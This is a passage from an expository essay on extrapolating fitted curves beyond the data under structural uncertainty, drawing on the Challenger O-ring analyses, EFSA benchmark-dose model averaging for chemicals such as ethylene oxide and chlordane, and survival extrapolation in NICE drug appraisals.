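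Most of the increase comes from the structure with squared temperature, which has a weight of only 0.063 but supplies about 43% of the total variance. A quadratic can turn over below 53°F, so under this structure the risk could either rise towards certainty in the cold or fall back towards zero, and the flight data are not enough to determine which. The structure's mean probability of erosion at 31°F is 0.54, but Draper's beta approximation gives more than a one-in-four chance that the probability is below 1% and about a one-in-three chance that it is above 99%.

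The quadratic candidate is also hard to defend. Draper cites strong engineering reasons, based on the properties of rubber, for thinking that the risk rises steadily as the temperature falls, and a curve that turns over contradicts them. An analyst who accepts these reasons could restrict the quadratic to curves where the risk keeps rising as the temperature falls, or exclude it.

The weight of the quadratic owes almost nothing to its fit. Adding squared temperature to the logit curve raises the log-likelihood by less than 0.1, so the weight is roughly what the penalty for a third coefficient leaves. Other reasonable conventions lead to other answers, which can be worked out from Draper's table:

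| Choice | Weight of the quadratic | Mean at 31°F | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draper's analysis | 0.063 | 0.88 | 0.047 |
| Ordinary BIC, without the 2π term | 0.027 | 0.88 | 0.042 |
| n = 23 flights instead of 138 joints | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.065 |
| Equal priors for four sets of predictors | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.076 |
| No quadratic | 0 | 0.90 | 0.028 |
| Three temperature-only links | 0 | 0.91 | 0.024 |

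Counting flights makes sense if joints on the same flight tend to fail together. In the row with four sets of predictors, the three links count as versions of one idea, that only temperature matters, and split a prior of 1/4. Draper's equal priors gave that idea half the total prior because it appeared in the list three times.

### Priors on structures and on coefficients

In the discussion printed with Draper's paper, the statistician A. P. Grieve objected that not everyone would consider the six structures equally likely beforehand, and wanted analysts to show how the conclusion changes with the prior. Draper had tried doubling or halving individual priors and found the results qualitatively similar. That is true of the mean, which stays between 0.84 and 0.91 in the table above, but the variance more than triples from the bottom row to the row with four sets of predictors.

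David Spiegelhalter, another discussant, pointed out that as the sample grows, nearly all the weight eventually goes to one candidate, even if every candidate is wrong. This is the candidate closest to the truth where the data are. With thousands of flights between 53°F and 81°F, the between-structure variance would therefore shrink almost to nothing, but the analyst would have no more reason than before to trust that candidate's curve at 31°F.

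The weights also depend on the prior for the coefficients within each structure, but Draper's approximation drops this prior. Raftery (1996) explains how to choose it in *Approximate Bayes Factors and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Generalised Linear Models*. The main tool is the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of two structures' marginal likelihoods. On Raftery's scale, a factor below 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", and one between 20 and 150 is strong evidence. In Draper's table, the factor for logit with temperature against no effect is about 57, which is strong evidence that temperature matters, while the factor for the best link against the worst is only 1.06.

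Comparing links takes care because their coefficients are on different scales, with logit's about 1.7 times as large as probit's for nearly the same curve. If an analyst gives a and b the same very flat prior under both links, the range of coefficients that fit the data is 1.7 times as wide for logit in each of the two directions. Logit's marginal likelihood and weight are then about three times as high as probit's (1.7² is 2.9), although the two curves are almost the same. Raftery avoids this by giving each link its own prior, on that link's scale. The analyst then compares each link with a constant-probability model and divides one Bayes factor by the other to compare the links.

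The width of the prior also matters. A very wide prior spreads its probability over coefficients that the data rule out, which lowers the marginal likelihood. As the prior widens, a structure with an extra coefficient eventually loses to the simpler one whatever the data are (Bartlett's paradox). A very narrow prior can do as much harm. Raftery gives an example in which two models fit equally well, but one needs a coefficient of 0.1 and the other 0.9. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 favours the first by about 600 to one. For variables rescaled to have a variance of 1, Raftery recommends prior standard deviations from 1 to 5 and suggests reporting results across that range.

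*Choosing the link function and accounting for link uncertainty* applies the same approximations and range of priors to whole families of links, each with a parameter that adjusts the curve's shape. An analyst can choose the family and the predictors together, which ordinary significance tests don't allow because the models being compared are not special cases of one another. Draper also embedded the logit link in a continuous family and got results similar to those from the six structures. With a family, the analyst doesn't have to decide how many near-copies of a curve to list, but still needs a prior on the shape parameter, which data over a short range constrain only weakly.

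### Assuming only that cold does not help

Lavine (1991) reanalysed the same flights with much weaker assumptions. Draper reports that Lavine tried links other than logit and a method that uses no formula for the curve. That method assumes little more than that joints fail independently and that the probability of erosion never falls as temperature drops.

Among all curves that never fall as the temperature drops, the best-fitting ones pass through the observed rate at 53°F, which is two joints in six, or 0.33. At 31°F the probability must therefore be at least 0.33, and every value from 0.33 to 1 fits the flight data equally well. The maximum likelihood estimate is that whole interval.

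Lavine's interval spans the values given by all the best-fitting monotone curves. Its ends match those of Draper's 90% interval only by coincidence. Draper's mixture puts 5% of its probability below 0.33 and half above 0.98, whereas Lavine's interval doesn't show which values inside it are more likely.

The bound is one-sided because all the flights in the data were launched above 31°F. The flight at 53°F supplied a lower limit, and a flight at 20°F would have supplied an upper one. Monotonicity likewise gives only a lower limit for an AI model that scores above every anchor. It can show that the model is over a decision threshold if the highest anchor is, but never that the model is under it.

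The lower limit is itself estimated from one flight, on which two of six joints failed. The one-sided 95% lower bound from that flight is only about 6%. Under monotonicity, the failure rate at 53°F is at least the average over the four coldest flights, so the analyst can pool them. Together they had five failures in 24 joints, which raises the bound to about 9%.

Some colder data did exist. National Academies Press' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* lists ground firings of single motors at 40, 45 and 49°F, with no erosion or blow-by recorded. Its logit curve, much like that of Dalal and colleagues, is fitted only to the flights and implies an erosion probability of roughly 0.8 per joint at 40°F. At that probability, a motor would have about a 1% chance of all three joints coming through undamaged. If ground firings were equivalent to flights, they would therefore be strong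 evidence against the steep curves. Engineers would have to judge whether they were equivalent, because the choice of link or weights cannot settle it.

Raftery argues that an envelope is wider than it needs to be. In a study of oral contraceptives and heart attacks, two models fitted about equally well but gave different relative risks for younger women, with 95% intervals of 2.4 to 6.5 and 3.7 to 19.4. The envelope, the cautious choice, would run from 2.4 to 19.4. Averaging gave 2.5 to 17.1, which Raftery regards as a formally justified way to shorten the envelope. The upper end moved between 13.7 and 17.9 as the prior width varied. That study had data on younger women, so the weights reflected evidence about them. The O-ring weights reflect fit at 53°F and above, which makes it harder to justify using them to shorten the interval at 31°F.

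### Why the decision came out the same

The choice on the night before the launch was whether to go ahead or wait for a warmer day. To compare these options, we need the probability of losing the shuttle, not just of eroding an O-ring. The National Academies Press analysis breaks the path from erosion to loss into steps. Gas had blown past the primary O-ring in 7 of 24 joints with erosion, and in 2 of those 7 the secondary O-ring had eroded too. No secondary O-ring had ever failed, so the probability for the last step has to come from judgement. One example in the analysis is a 25% chance of failure once the secondary O-ring erodes.

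With those numbers, an erosion probability of 0.95 at 31°F gives about an 11% chance that at least one of the six joints fails. Lavine's lower limit of 0.33 gives about 4%. For a 70°F day, the same calculation with the fitted logit curve gives about 0.3%. Launching in the cold made sense only if avoiding a delay was worth a risk of several percent to the shuttle and its crew. Waiting for a warmer day would have been pointless only under the one of Draper's six structures that has no temperature effect, and that structure has a weight of half a percent.

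The methods agreed because the acceptable risk was far below almost everything the plausible curves predicted. The choice was the same whether the mean was 0.85 or 0.97 and whether the variance was 0.024 or 0.076. Draper notes that acknowledging structural uncertainty only strengthened the case against launching. In the invented five-anchor example, by contrast, some curves put the new model above the threshold and others put it below, so the decision depends on how the curves are weighted.

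In Draper's other example, the wider analysis could have changed decisions. In 1980 a working group at Stanford University forecast oil prices with ten economic models under each of 12 scenarios, but its report concentrated on one reference scenario. The ten models' forecasts for 1986 under that scenario imply a 90% range of $27 to $51 a barrel. Governments and companies invested an estimated $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these. The price in 1986 was about $13. Draper averaged over all 12 scenarios and allowed for error in each forecast, which widened the 90% range to between $20 and $92 and would have encouraged more hedging. The actual price was still below the 1st percentile, which was about $14.

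## Chemical safety: curves that agree at high doses and part at low ones

Toxicologists face the same problem at the other end of the curve. They test chemicals on animals at high doses because a small study can't reveal a rare effect. If a dose gave one animal in 100,000 a tumour, a group of 50 would almost certainly contain none. But the decision is about the much lower doses that people get from food, air and water, so toxicologists have to extrapolate down from the doses they tested.

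Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, compared two distributions of people's sensitivity to a toxin, a log-normal and a gamma, which agree fairly closely over most of the observable range. But at the dose where the log-normal curve gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, the gamma curve gives a risk of 1 in 100.

### Ethylene oxide and chlordane

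Ethylene oxide is a gas used to sterilize medical supplies. Epidemiologists studied breast cancer among 5,138 women who had worked with it, 232 of whom developed the disease. They estimated each woman's cumulative exposure x in ppm-days (parts per million in the air multiplied by days of exposure), leaving out the most recent 15 years. They fitted curves for the relative risk, which is an exposed woman's risk divided by an unexposed woman's. From each curve they calculated the constant lifetime concentration that would cause a 1% excess lifetime risk.

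| Curve | Relative risk | Concentration for 1% excess risk (ppm) | AIC | Akaike weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1 + β√x | 0.0016 | 1949.5 | 0.47 |
| Two-piece line | A line whose slope changes at 5,800 ppm-days | 0.0100 | 1950.9 | 0.23 |
| Linear-exponential | 1 + βx·exp(γx) | 0.0113 | 1951.8 | 0.15 |
| Straight line | 1 + βx | 0.0400 | 1952.3 | 0.12 |
| Log | 1 + β·log x | 0.00005 | 1954.3 | 0.04 |

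The highest concentration is 800 times the lowest. All five curves fit significantly better than a model without exposure. The log curve fits worst, but its AIC is less than 5 above the best, well short of the difference of 10 at which Burnham and Anderson would dismiss a curve. The ranking also depends on how coefficients are counted. The investigators placed the bend in the two-piece line by trying many positions and keeping the best, but did not count its position as a fitted coefficient. Counting it would add 2 to that curve's AIC and move it from second place to fourth.

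Some of the workers had cumulative exposures as low as these concentrations would produce over a lifetime. A woman who breathed 0.01 ppm from birth would accumulate about 260 ppm-days by the age of 85, allowing for the 15-year lag. But a 1% excess risk means a relative risk of only about 1.06, and the least exposed tenth of the exposed cases numbered 17 women, too few to reveal a 6% increase. The more heavily exposed workers therefore largely determine each curve's shape at the low end. When the investigators dropped the top 5% of exposures, the straight line's estimate halved, from 0.040 to 0.020 ppm.

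The investigators preferred the two-piece line, partly for its fit and partly because it is straight at low exposures. They advised against averaging when the candidates differ so much. Their weighted average was 0.013 ppm, close to the plain average, while the Akaike weights in the table give 0.009 ppm. Half of the 0.009 ppm comes from the straight line, which has only 12% of the weight but gives by far the largest concentration. Leaving it out would lower the Akaike-weighted average to about 0.005 ppm.

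Chlordane, a termite poison that causes liver tumours in mice, gives a more extreme example. In 1993 a committee of the National Academies compared its own version of a biological model of tumour growth with the original, using data on male mice given 0, 5, 25 and 50 ppm. At each of these doses, the two versions' predictions were within one mouse of the observed count and of each other. At 1 ppm, however, the committee's version gave a risk about 39 times as high as the original's. The factor was about 24,000 at 0.1 ppm and about 23 million at 0.01 ppm.

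### Benchmark doses

Regulators can avoid some of this disagreement by asking the curve for less. The *benchmark dose* is the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a small specified effect, called the benchmark response. For yes-or-no outcomes such as tumours, the effect is usually an extra risk of 10%:

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

where P(d) is the probability of the outcome at dose d. If 5% of untreated animals develop a tumour, the benchmark dose is the dose at which 14.5% do. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, the current method of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), advise choosing a response within the observed range so that no extrapolation is needed. Regulators then normally use the lower bound of the interval around the benchmark dose.

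The older starting point was the highest tested dose with no statistically significant harm. This rewards weak studies, because a study with few animals misses more effects and so tends to give a higher "safe" dose. More and colleagues note that the undetected extra risk at such a dose may exceed 10%. With a benchmark dose, a weak study usually lowers the bound instead, because it widens the interval.

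Regulators then apply a stated rule to extrapolate from the benchmark dose to the doses people encounter. According to Crump and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) draws a straight line down to zero for carcinogens, unless there is good evidence that the relation is not linear. For other harms, it divides the starting dose by factors that allow for differences between animals and people, differences among people and gaps in the data. EFSA often uses a *margin of exposure*, which is the starting dose divided by people's actual exposure. For carcinogens that damage DNA, it treats a margin of at least 10,000 as a low concern. If risk fell in proportion to dose, a dose 10,000 times lower than one with a 10% risk would have a risk of 1 in 100,000.

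Different extrapolation rules can give very different answers from the same starting dose. *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012) describes an early proposal by Mantel and Bryan to extrapolate along a probit curve in the logarithm of the dose, with a slope fixed at one. To lower the risk from 1% to 1 in 100 million, their rule divides the dose by about 1,900, while a straight line divides it by a million. Neither figure comes from data on low doses. EPA warned in its 1986 cancer guidelines that the true risk might be as low as zero. Stating the rule lets people dispute it separately from the fit.

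The starting point of EPA's straight line still matters if the fitted curve bends sharply near zero. Under the square-root curve for ethylene oxide, a hundredth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk, so starting the line at a 0.1% risk instead of 1% would make it ten times as steep. Under the straight-line curve, the choice would make almost no difference. This is why the investigators wanted a curve that was nearly straight at low exposures.

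### How EFSA averages the curves

Several curves may still give different benchmark doses, so EFSA averages over them. For yes-or-no outcomes, More and colleagues use eight candidates: exponential, inverse exponential, Hill, log-normal, gamma, two-stage, probit and logistic. All rise steadily with dose and approach 100% at very high doses. For measurements such as body weight, they use another eight curves to describe the typical response and combine each with either a normal or a log-normal distribution of individual results, giving 16 candidates.

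Each of the eight curves for yes-or-no outcomes has three parameters. EFSA rewrites the curves so that two of the parameters are the background risk and the benchmark dose, while the third affects steepness. The first two get prior distributions defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and a number for how sharply the distribution peaks. By default these priors are wide and flat. An analyst can replace them with narrower ones based on earlier experiments or expert judgement, but has to justify the choice. Because the benchmark dose means the same thing in every curve, this approach avoids Raftery's problem of coefficients on different scales.

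The candidates start with equal probabilities, and the averaging follows the same steps as Draper's analysis of the O-rings. The software usually estimates each marginal likelihood with a quick approximation, but analysts can switch to a slower, more accurate method if the fits look wrong. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting mixture for the benchmark dose bound a 90% credible interval.

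Taking a low percentile of a mixture is quite different from averaging the doses. For ethylene oxide, the log curve's 4% weight lies almost entirely below 0.0001 ppm, so it makes up most of the lowest 5% of the mixture. If we read the published confidence limits as percentiles, the mixture's lower bound is below 0.0003 ppm, while the average dose is 0.009 ppm. A poorly fitting curve with a weight of about 5% can therefore largely determine the number regulators use.

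EFSA's procedure includes checks for such cases. More and colleagues say that averaging works well if at least one candidate fits well, so they compare the best candidate with a model that reproduces the observed rates exactly. They also call for expert review in any of these situations:

- the benchmark dose is more than 20 times its lower bound;
- the upper bound is more than 50 times the lower bound;
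- the benchmark dose is less than a tenth of the lowest dose tested.

The last of these restricts how far the curve may extend below the data, and an AI developer could set a similar limit on proxy scores. More and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs have no theoretical basis and that nobody had tested them empirically.

### The dispute since 2022

RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, formally objected in 2023. It wanted fewer curves, all with parameters that had the same biological meaning, according to the minutes of a meeting between the two bodies (EFSA, 2024). It also complained that EFSA gave no clear instructions for setting priors. In one of RIVM's examples, changing the unit from centimetres to millimetres changed the benchmark dose by a factor of up to 50 in one of the 16 models, but the averaged result stayed the same.

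RIVM also opposed EFSA's return to the highest dose without significant harm when data are poor. Data too weak to give a useful interval are also too weak to show that a dose is harmless, and reporting a single dose hides this. That objection seems right, and it applies to any procedure that replaces a very wide interval with a single number.

EFSA has kept the method but agreed to change how people use it. According to EFSA's *2nd Working Group meeting on Benchmark Dose Modelling* (2025), the two bodies agreed in February 2025 on a user manual and on sensitivity analyses that include all the models and distributions. The guidance still doesn't cover human studies without an unexposed group, such as one on dioxin and sperm counts in which analysts had no zero-exposure data from which to measure a change.

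RIVM researchers and others then argued for a smaller set of curves. Cortiñas Abrahantes, Solazzo and colleagues (2025) replied in *Letter to the Editor* that a varied set protects against choosing the wrong form. Aerts, Kremer and colleagues (2026) have since set out the averaging method in a journal article, *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination*. EFSA (2026) is also revising its 2005 opinion on the margin of exposure, so the rule for the remaining distance may change too. Not all regulators elsewhere have adopted averaging, and COT, the UK's advisory committee on toxicity, considers the differences between regulators' methods one of the main obstacles to using benchmark doses.

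### Simulations of averaging and selection

Simulations can show how often each method gives a safe answer, because the analyst knows the true curve. In *Simulation-based assessment of model selection criteria*, Yoshii, Nishiura and colleagues (2020) started with three rat datasets. They fitted nine curves to each dataset and treated the one with the lowest AIC as the true curve. They then generated 1,000 artificial experiments from each true curve, refitted all nine curves to every experiment and applied several rules for choosing or averaging them.

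The table shows how often the resulting lower bound fell below the true benchmark dose for a 10% extra risk. A well-calibrated bound would do so 95% of the time.

| Rule | 1-aminoanthraquinone (13 rats per dose) | 2-ethylhexyl vinyl ether (6 rats per dose) | Acrylamide (48 rats per dose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with the lowest AIC | 88.4% | 66.7% | 89.0% |
| Average of the three curves with the lowest AIC | 99.8% | 66.7% | 93.9% |
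| Average of all nine curves | 99.6% | 66.7% | 98.2% |
| Curve with the lowest bound | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Picking the curve with the lowest AIC gave too few safe bounds in all three cases. It found the true curve in only 33% to 38% of the experiments, even though that curve was always among the nine. Averaging did better in two cases, but with six rats per dose it was no safer than picking one curve.

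Yoshii and colleagues also measured error as the squared distance between each bound and the bound from the original data, divided by the original bound. For 1-aminoanthraquinone, the average error was 120.9 with the lowest-AIC curve, 4.7 with the average of the best three and 0.4 with the lowest bound. For the vinyl ether, the errors were 20.7, 3.6 and 17.8. The lowest bound, which is the cautious end of an envelope, was almost always safe but sometimes far from the original bound. Yoshii and colleagues recommend averaging the best three because it never performed worst, a modest claim based on three data sets.

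EFSA simulated 1,000 data sets for its dispute with RIVM. The intervals from RIVM's software missed the true benchmark dose in 40% of them, while EFSA's intervals always contained it. The example shows a weakness in the older method, but EFSA chose it for that purpose. EFSA's 90% intervals were also wider than necessary here, since they never missed the true dose.

Yoshii and colleagues always included the true curve among the candidates, so their results don't show what happens when it is missing, as it may often be in practice. Cortiñas Abrahantes and colleagues tested 3,755 sets of organ weights and found that 17.2% were inconsistent with both the normal and the log-normal distribution, the only two that EFSA uses. They cite the tests as a reason to allow both distributions, but the same result shows that neither may be the true one.

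If no candidate matches the true curve, more data can make the interval worse. Nearly all the weight eventually goes to one wrong candidate, as Spiegelhalter warned in the O-ring discussion, and the interval narrows around that candidate's benchmark dose. If that dose differs from the true benchmark dose, the interval eventually excludes the true dose almost every time. EFSA's check against the observed rates can catch a poor fit at the tested doses, but it can't detect a curve that fits at those doses and is wrong between them.

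The possible error is limited within the tested range. Suppose large groups of animals show an extra risk of 4% at a dose of 10 and 15% at a dose of 30. If risk never falls as the dose rises, the true benchmark dose for a 10% extra risk is between 10 and 30, whatever the shape of the curve. Below the lowest tested dose, the same assumption only places the risk between the background level and the risk at that dose. Omitting a curve from the average is therefore much less dangerous when the analyst estimates a benchmark dose than when the analyst extends the average to very low doses.

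### Choosing a curve by its mechanism

Knowledge of how a chemical causes cancer might settle the shape of the curve where data cannot. Kenny Crump and colleagues made an influential argument of this kind in 1976. People develop cancer without being exposed to any particular chemical, so some process is already producing tumours. Suppose that the chemical adds to this process. Let H(x) be the probability of a tumour when the process runs at level x, let b be the background level and let a dose d raise the level to b + d. For small doses, the added risk is then

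H(b + d) − H(b) ≈ H′(b) × d

where H′(b) is the slope of H at the background level. The added risk is therefore proportional to the dose whatever the overall shape of H, provided that H is smooth and rising at b.

For example, let H(x) = 1 − exp(−x²) and b = 0.1, which gives a background risk of about 1%. A dose of 0.001 then adds a risk of about 2 in 10,000. If the chemical instead worked through a separate process with the same formula but no background activity, the same dose would add a risk of only about 1 in a million. The argument can hold even if each person has a threshold below which the chemical does no harm, because background processes may already have brought some people to their threshold.

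The weak point is the assumption that the chemical adds to the background process. Idahosa-Taylor notes that this may be invalid, and that the alternative, independence, is hard to verify and can change the estimated risk enormously. An older argument for linearity came from radiation research, where a single particle hitting DNA might start a cancer. But a chemical must reach the DNA and escape the body's defences before it can do the same damage, and any of those steps could make the curve nonlinear.

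Even if the assumption is right, it implies only that the relation is linear at very low doses, not how steep the line is. In the example, the 10% benchmark dose is about 0.24, and a line from there to zero is about twice as steep as the true curve near zero. With a background risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, it would be about 16 times as steep. Regulators may accept this overestimate as caution. But for a curve that flattens as the dose rises, like the square-root curve for ethylene oxide, the straight line understates the risk at low doses.

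A detailed biological model may still require a choice of curve, but at a different step. Both chlordane models assumed that the chemical speeds up the division of partly transformed cells, and they differed only in the formula relating dose to growth rate. At 0.1 and 0.01 ppm, their growth rates differed only in the sixth decimal place, which no experiment is likely to detect. In the original version, each tenfold cut in a low dose reduced the risk about 10,000-fold, because the modellers had chosen an exponent of 4 by analogy with other responses rather than measuring it. The National Academies committee concluded that narrowing the uncertainty would take a better understanding of how low doses affect the cells, which tumour counts at high doses cannot provide.

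Crump and colleagues later criticized a mechanistic argument for a different curve. The argument is that many independent factors multiply together to determine a person's sensitivity, so by the central limit theorem, sensitivity is approximately log-normal across the population. They found no evidence that the factors combine in this way. Even in an idealized case with ten such factors, the approximation was good for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but poor in the tail, where it gave a risk of 1 in 100 million when the true risk was 1 in 100,000.

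## Drug appraisal: testing whether the best-fitting curve extrapolates best

Drug appraisers extrapolate into the future, so later data can show whether they chose a good curve. In England and Wales, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the National Health Service should pay for a new treatment by weighing the extra cost against the extra benefit over patients' whole lives. The benefit depends on mean survival, which is the area under the survival curve (a plot of the share of patients still alive over time). Most trials stop long before everyone has died, so companies have to extend the curve. Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard (2020), in *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment*, cite a review of cancer submissions from 2017 in which the economic models ran for 31.4 years on average, 15 times the median follow-up. Here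 time takes the place of the proxy score, and the observed range ends when the trial does.

The candidate curves differ in their *hazard*, the death rate among patients still alive. An exponential curve keeps the hazard constant. Weibull, gamma and Gompertz curves let it rise or fall steadily, and log-normal and log-logistic curves let it rise and then fall. The generalised gamma has three coefficients and includes several of the simpler curves as special cases.

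The choice of survival model can greatly change a drug's estimated value. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* (Latimer and Adler, 2022) describes an appraisal of pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy, for advanced oesophageal cancer. The committee found four survival models credible. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years per patient (a year in poor health counts as less than one), and the cost of each such year was twice as high under the least optimistic model as under the most optimistic. More flexible curves don't solve the problem. A spline can follow every bend in the trial data, but if the hazard is rising when the trial ends, the spline usually keeps it rising.

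### A test with a known answer

To test a selection rule directly, an analyst can choose a true curve, simulate patients from it and hide everything that happens after the trial ends. They can then apply the rule to the remaining data and compare the extrapolation with the true curve. Gallacher and colleagues did this with four trials that NICE had relied on.

| Drug and disease | Patients with an event | Longest follow-up | Horizon of the economic model |
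|---|---|---|---|
| Dacomitinib, lung cancer | 103 of 227 | 46 months | 15 years |
| Pembrolizumab, urothelial cancer | 437 of 542 | 18 months | 35 years |
| Pertuzumab, early breast cancer | 171 of 2,400 | 48 months | 52 years |
| Venetoclax, leukaemia | 15 of 194 | 38 months | 20 years |

The event was death in the dacomitinib and venetoclax trials. In the other two it also included the cancer's growth or return.

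Gallacher and colleagues fitted an exponential, a Weibull and a generalised gamma curve to each trial and treated each of the 12 fitted curves as the truth in one scenario. They simulated 10,000 trials per scenario and cut off the follow-up roughly as in the real trial. They fitted eight curves to each simulated trial, the seven above and the generalised F, which has four coefficients, and selected the one with the lowest AIC, the lowest BIC or the highest likelihood. They used the selected curve to estimate the mean time before an event, counted up to the horizon of the economic model, and recorded how often the estimate came within 10% of the true mean.

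The table gives their results for two of the trials. The last three columns show the share of estimates within 10% of the truth.

| Trial and true curve | AIC finds the true form | BIC finds the true form | Accurate, AIC | Accurate, BIC | Accurate, true form always used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab, exponential | 71% | 96% | 77% | 84% | 86% |
| Pembrolizumab, Weibull | 34% | 26% | 60% | 66% | 76% |
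| Pembrolizumab, generalised gamma | 94% | 92% | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| Pertuzumab, exponential | 65% | 94% | 67% | 93% | 99% |
| Pertuzumab, Weibull | 7% | 1% | 23% | 25% | 60% |
| Pertuzumab, generalised gamma | 5% | 4% | 18% | 15% | 20% |

Selecting by likelihood alone, with no penalty for extra coefficients, gave fewer accurate estimates than either criterion in every row.

In the pertuzumab Weibull scenario, only about 7% of patients had an event during the trial, so the data covered just the start of the curve. AIC and BIC almost never selected the Weibull form, and about a quarter of the resulting estimates were accurate. Always using the Weibull would have given accurate estimates 60% of the time. The difference is due to structural uncertainty. The other 40% of estimates missed despite using the right form because of parametric uncertainty.

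The BIC did so badly at selecting the Weibull because it penalises extra coefficients. With 2,400 patients, a second coefficient has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.9 to improve the BIC, and four years of data rarely contain that much evidence of a changing hazard. With the fitted generalised gamma curve, which was almost identical to the Weibull for this trial, the exponential had the lowest BIC in 86% of runs, and its estimates were 14% too high on average.

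In the pembrolizumab generalised gamma scenario, by contrast, almost all of the error that remained after AIC selection came from estimating the parameters. Most patients had an event, and the hazard in the real trial dropped sharply after two months, which simple curves can't follow. The AIC chose the right form in 94% of runs, yet only 25% of the estimates were accurate. Choosing the right form every time would have raised this to just 26%. The true mean was 12.0 months, and the middle 90% of estimates from the correct form ranged from 7.7 to 19.2 months. Finding the right form was still worthwhile, because the exponential, Weibull, gamma, log-normal and log-logistic curves were almost never accurate and underestimated the mean by 39% to 57% on average.

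A wrong form can even give better estimates than the true one. In the pertuzumab scenario where the true form was a generalised gamma, always using the plain gamma curve gave accurate estimates in 65% of runs, compared with 20% for the generalised gamma. The plain gamma's estimates were about 4% too high on average, but they varied much less because the curve has one coefficient fewer. Even an analyst who knows the true form may therefore do better with a simpler curve if the data are too thin to estimate all the true form's coefficients.

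### When fit is a good guide

When follow-up continued until every simulated patient had had an event, all three selection rules gave nearly identical and unbiased estimates, and the BIC was slightly better in most scenarios. The BIC also had the highest share of accurate estimates in all three pembrolizumab rows of the table, where follow-up was short but most events had already happened. Gallacher and colleagues conclude that the BIC is the better guide once data are mature, but add that this may depend on the true curve always being among the candidates.

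Beca, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of limited sample size and follow-up on single event survival extrapolation*, also favoured the BIC. They simulated trials of 30 to 500 patients from an exponential curve and cut off each trial's follow-up at successive points, each after a further 10% of patients had died. The BIC identified the exponential in 92% of cases on average and the AIC in 68%. But the exponential is the simplest candidate, so a criterion that strongly penalizes extra coefficients was bound to do well. The AIC's penalty is lighter, so even in a large trial it selects a curve with a needless second coefficient about 16% of the time by chance.

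When Beca and colleagues used the exponential throughout, about 95% of their 95% intervals for mean survival up to a fixed horizon contained the true value. Fewer did when they let the AIC or BIC pick the curve, because they calculated each interval as if the selected form were certain. Small trials had large errors in any case, and knowing the right form reduced the error only in the larger samples.

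### Averaging the extrapolations

In *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment Using Model Averaging*, Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard (2021) reused the 12 scenarios to test averaging. One method weighted the eight estimates by BIC to approximate Bayesian model averaging. Another took a plain average of the curves whose AIC or BIC was within a set distance of the best, with limits from 2 to 10. They also tried a plain average of all eight.

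In every scenario, the best averaging method had a mean squared error at least as low as the best selection rule's, and usually lower. BIC weighting never had the lowest squared error. Averaging raised the share of estimates within 10% of the truth in four scenarios, lowered it in four and made no real difference in four.

BIC weights can put nearly all the weight on one curve. Gallacher and colleagues point out that a BIC difference of 5 between two candidates gives the better one 92.4% of the weight. The five-anchor example avoided this because its curves all had two coefficients. In a trial of 2,400 patients, an exponential and a Weibull that fit equally well get weights of 98% and 2% from the penalty alone. Some statisticians recommend counting events instead of patients. With 171 events, the weights would be 93% and 7%.

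Gallacher and colleagues then removed implausible curves before averaging. NICE committees do this by comparing predictions with outside studies or expert opinion. The simulated drugs had no outside studies, so the investigators excluded every curve whose mean differed from the true mean by more than 25%. A plain average of the remaining curves had the lowest squared error in 9 of the 12 scenarios. The wider AIC and BIC limits also beat BIC weighting in at least eight. BIC weighting did best mainly when the true curve was exponential.

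This test favours averaging because its filter keeps only estimates within 25% of the truth, and any average of those is also within 25%. A real committee would not have such a reliable filter. Gallacher and colleagues partly addressed this by centring the filter on a value 10% too high or too low. Averaging still did at least as well as the best selection rule in the Weibull and generalised gamma scenarios, but it did worse in the exponential ones. The evidence supports a plain average over a carefully screened candidate set, though its benefit depends on the screening.

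In 2021 they knew of no NICE appraisal that had used Bayesian model averaging, and suspected that its complexity put people off. Statisticians have since extended the method to more flexible survival curves. *Averaging polyhazard models using Piecewise deterministic Monte Carlo* (2024) applies it to kidney transplant data in which many patients' survival times were unknown. *Sticky Manifold Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo for Bayesian Model Averaging* (Shiba, Hardcastle and Kamatani, 2026) develops a sampler that moves between families of survival curves in a single run.

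### Early forecasts and later follow-up

Forecasts submitted to NICE have held up fairly well over short periods. *A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (2018) covers 11 appraisals of cancer immunotherapies. Ten had survival data when the company applied, and later publications extended those data by 18 months on average. The reviewers compared each company's survival forecast with the newer data halfway through the extension, about nine months after the original data ended. The forecasts were 1.9 percentage points too low on average, with errors ranging from 9.2 points too low to 4.6 points too high.

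Some of this error came from the original data. Few patients remain under observation near the end of a trial, so the last part of an observed survival curve is unreliable. With longer follow-up, the observed survival at the end of the original period changed by up to 9.6 points.

The review is evidence that appraisers' forecasts can be good, but it doesn't show that the best-fitting curve extrapolates best. Companies also used judgement, and in five of the 11 appraisals they adjusted the long-term forecast with outside data. Nine months is a small part of a forecast that may run for decades. Merck Sharp & Dohme, which makes one of the drugs, funded the review.

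### Ruling out curves with outside information

The simulations left out death rates in the general population, which appraisers know. In the pertuzumab exponential scenario, the true curve implies that about a third of the patients are still event-free 52 years after treatment, when hardly any would still be alive, whatever the drug did for their cancer. Appraisers could reject this curve using a table of those death rates, even though it fits the trial data well.

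*Excess hazard* models build this knowledge into the fit. They split a patient's death rate at time t into two parts:

h(t) = h*(t) + λ(t)

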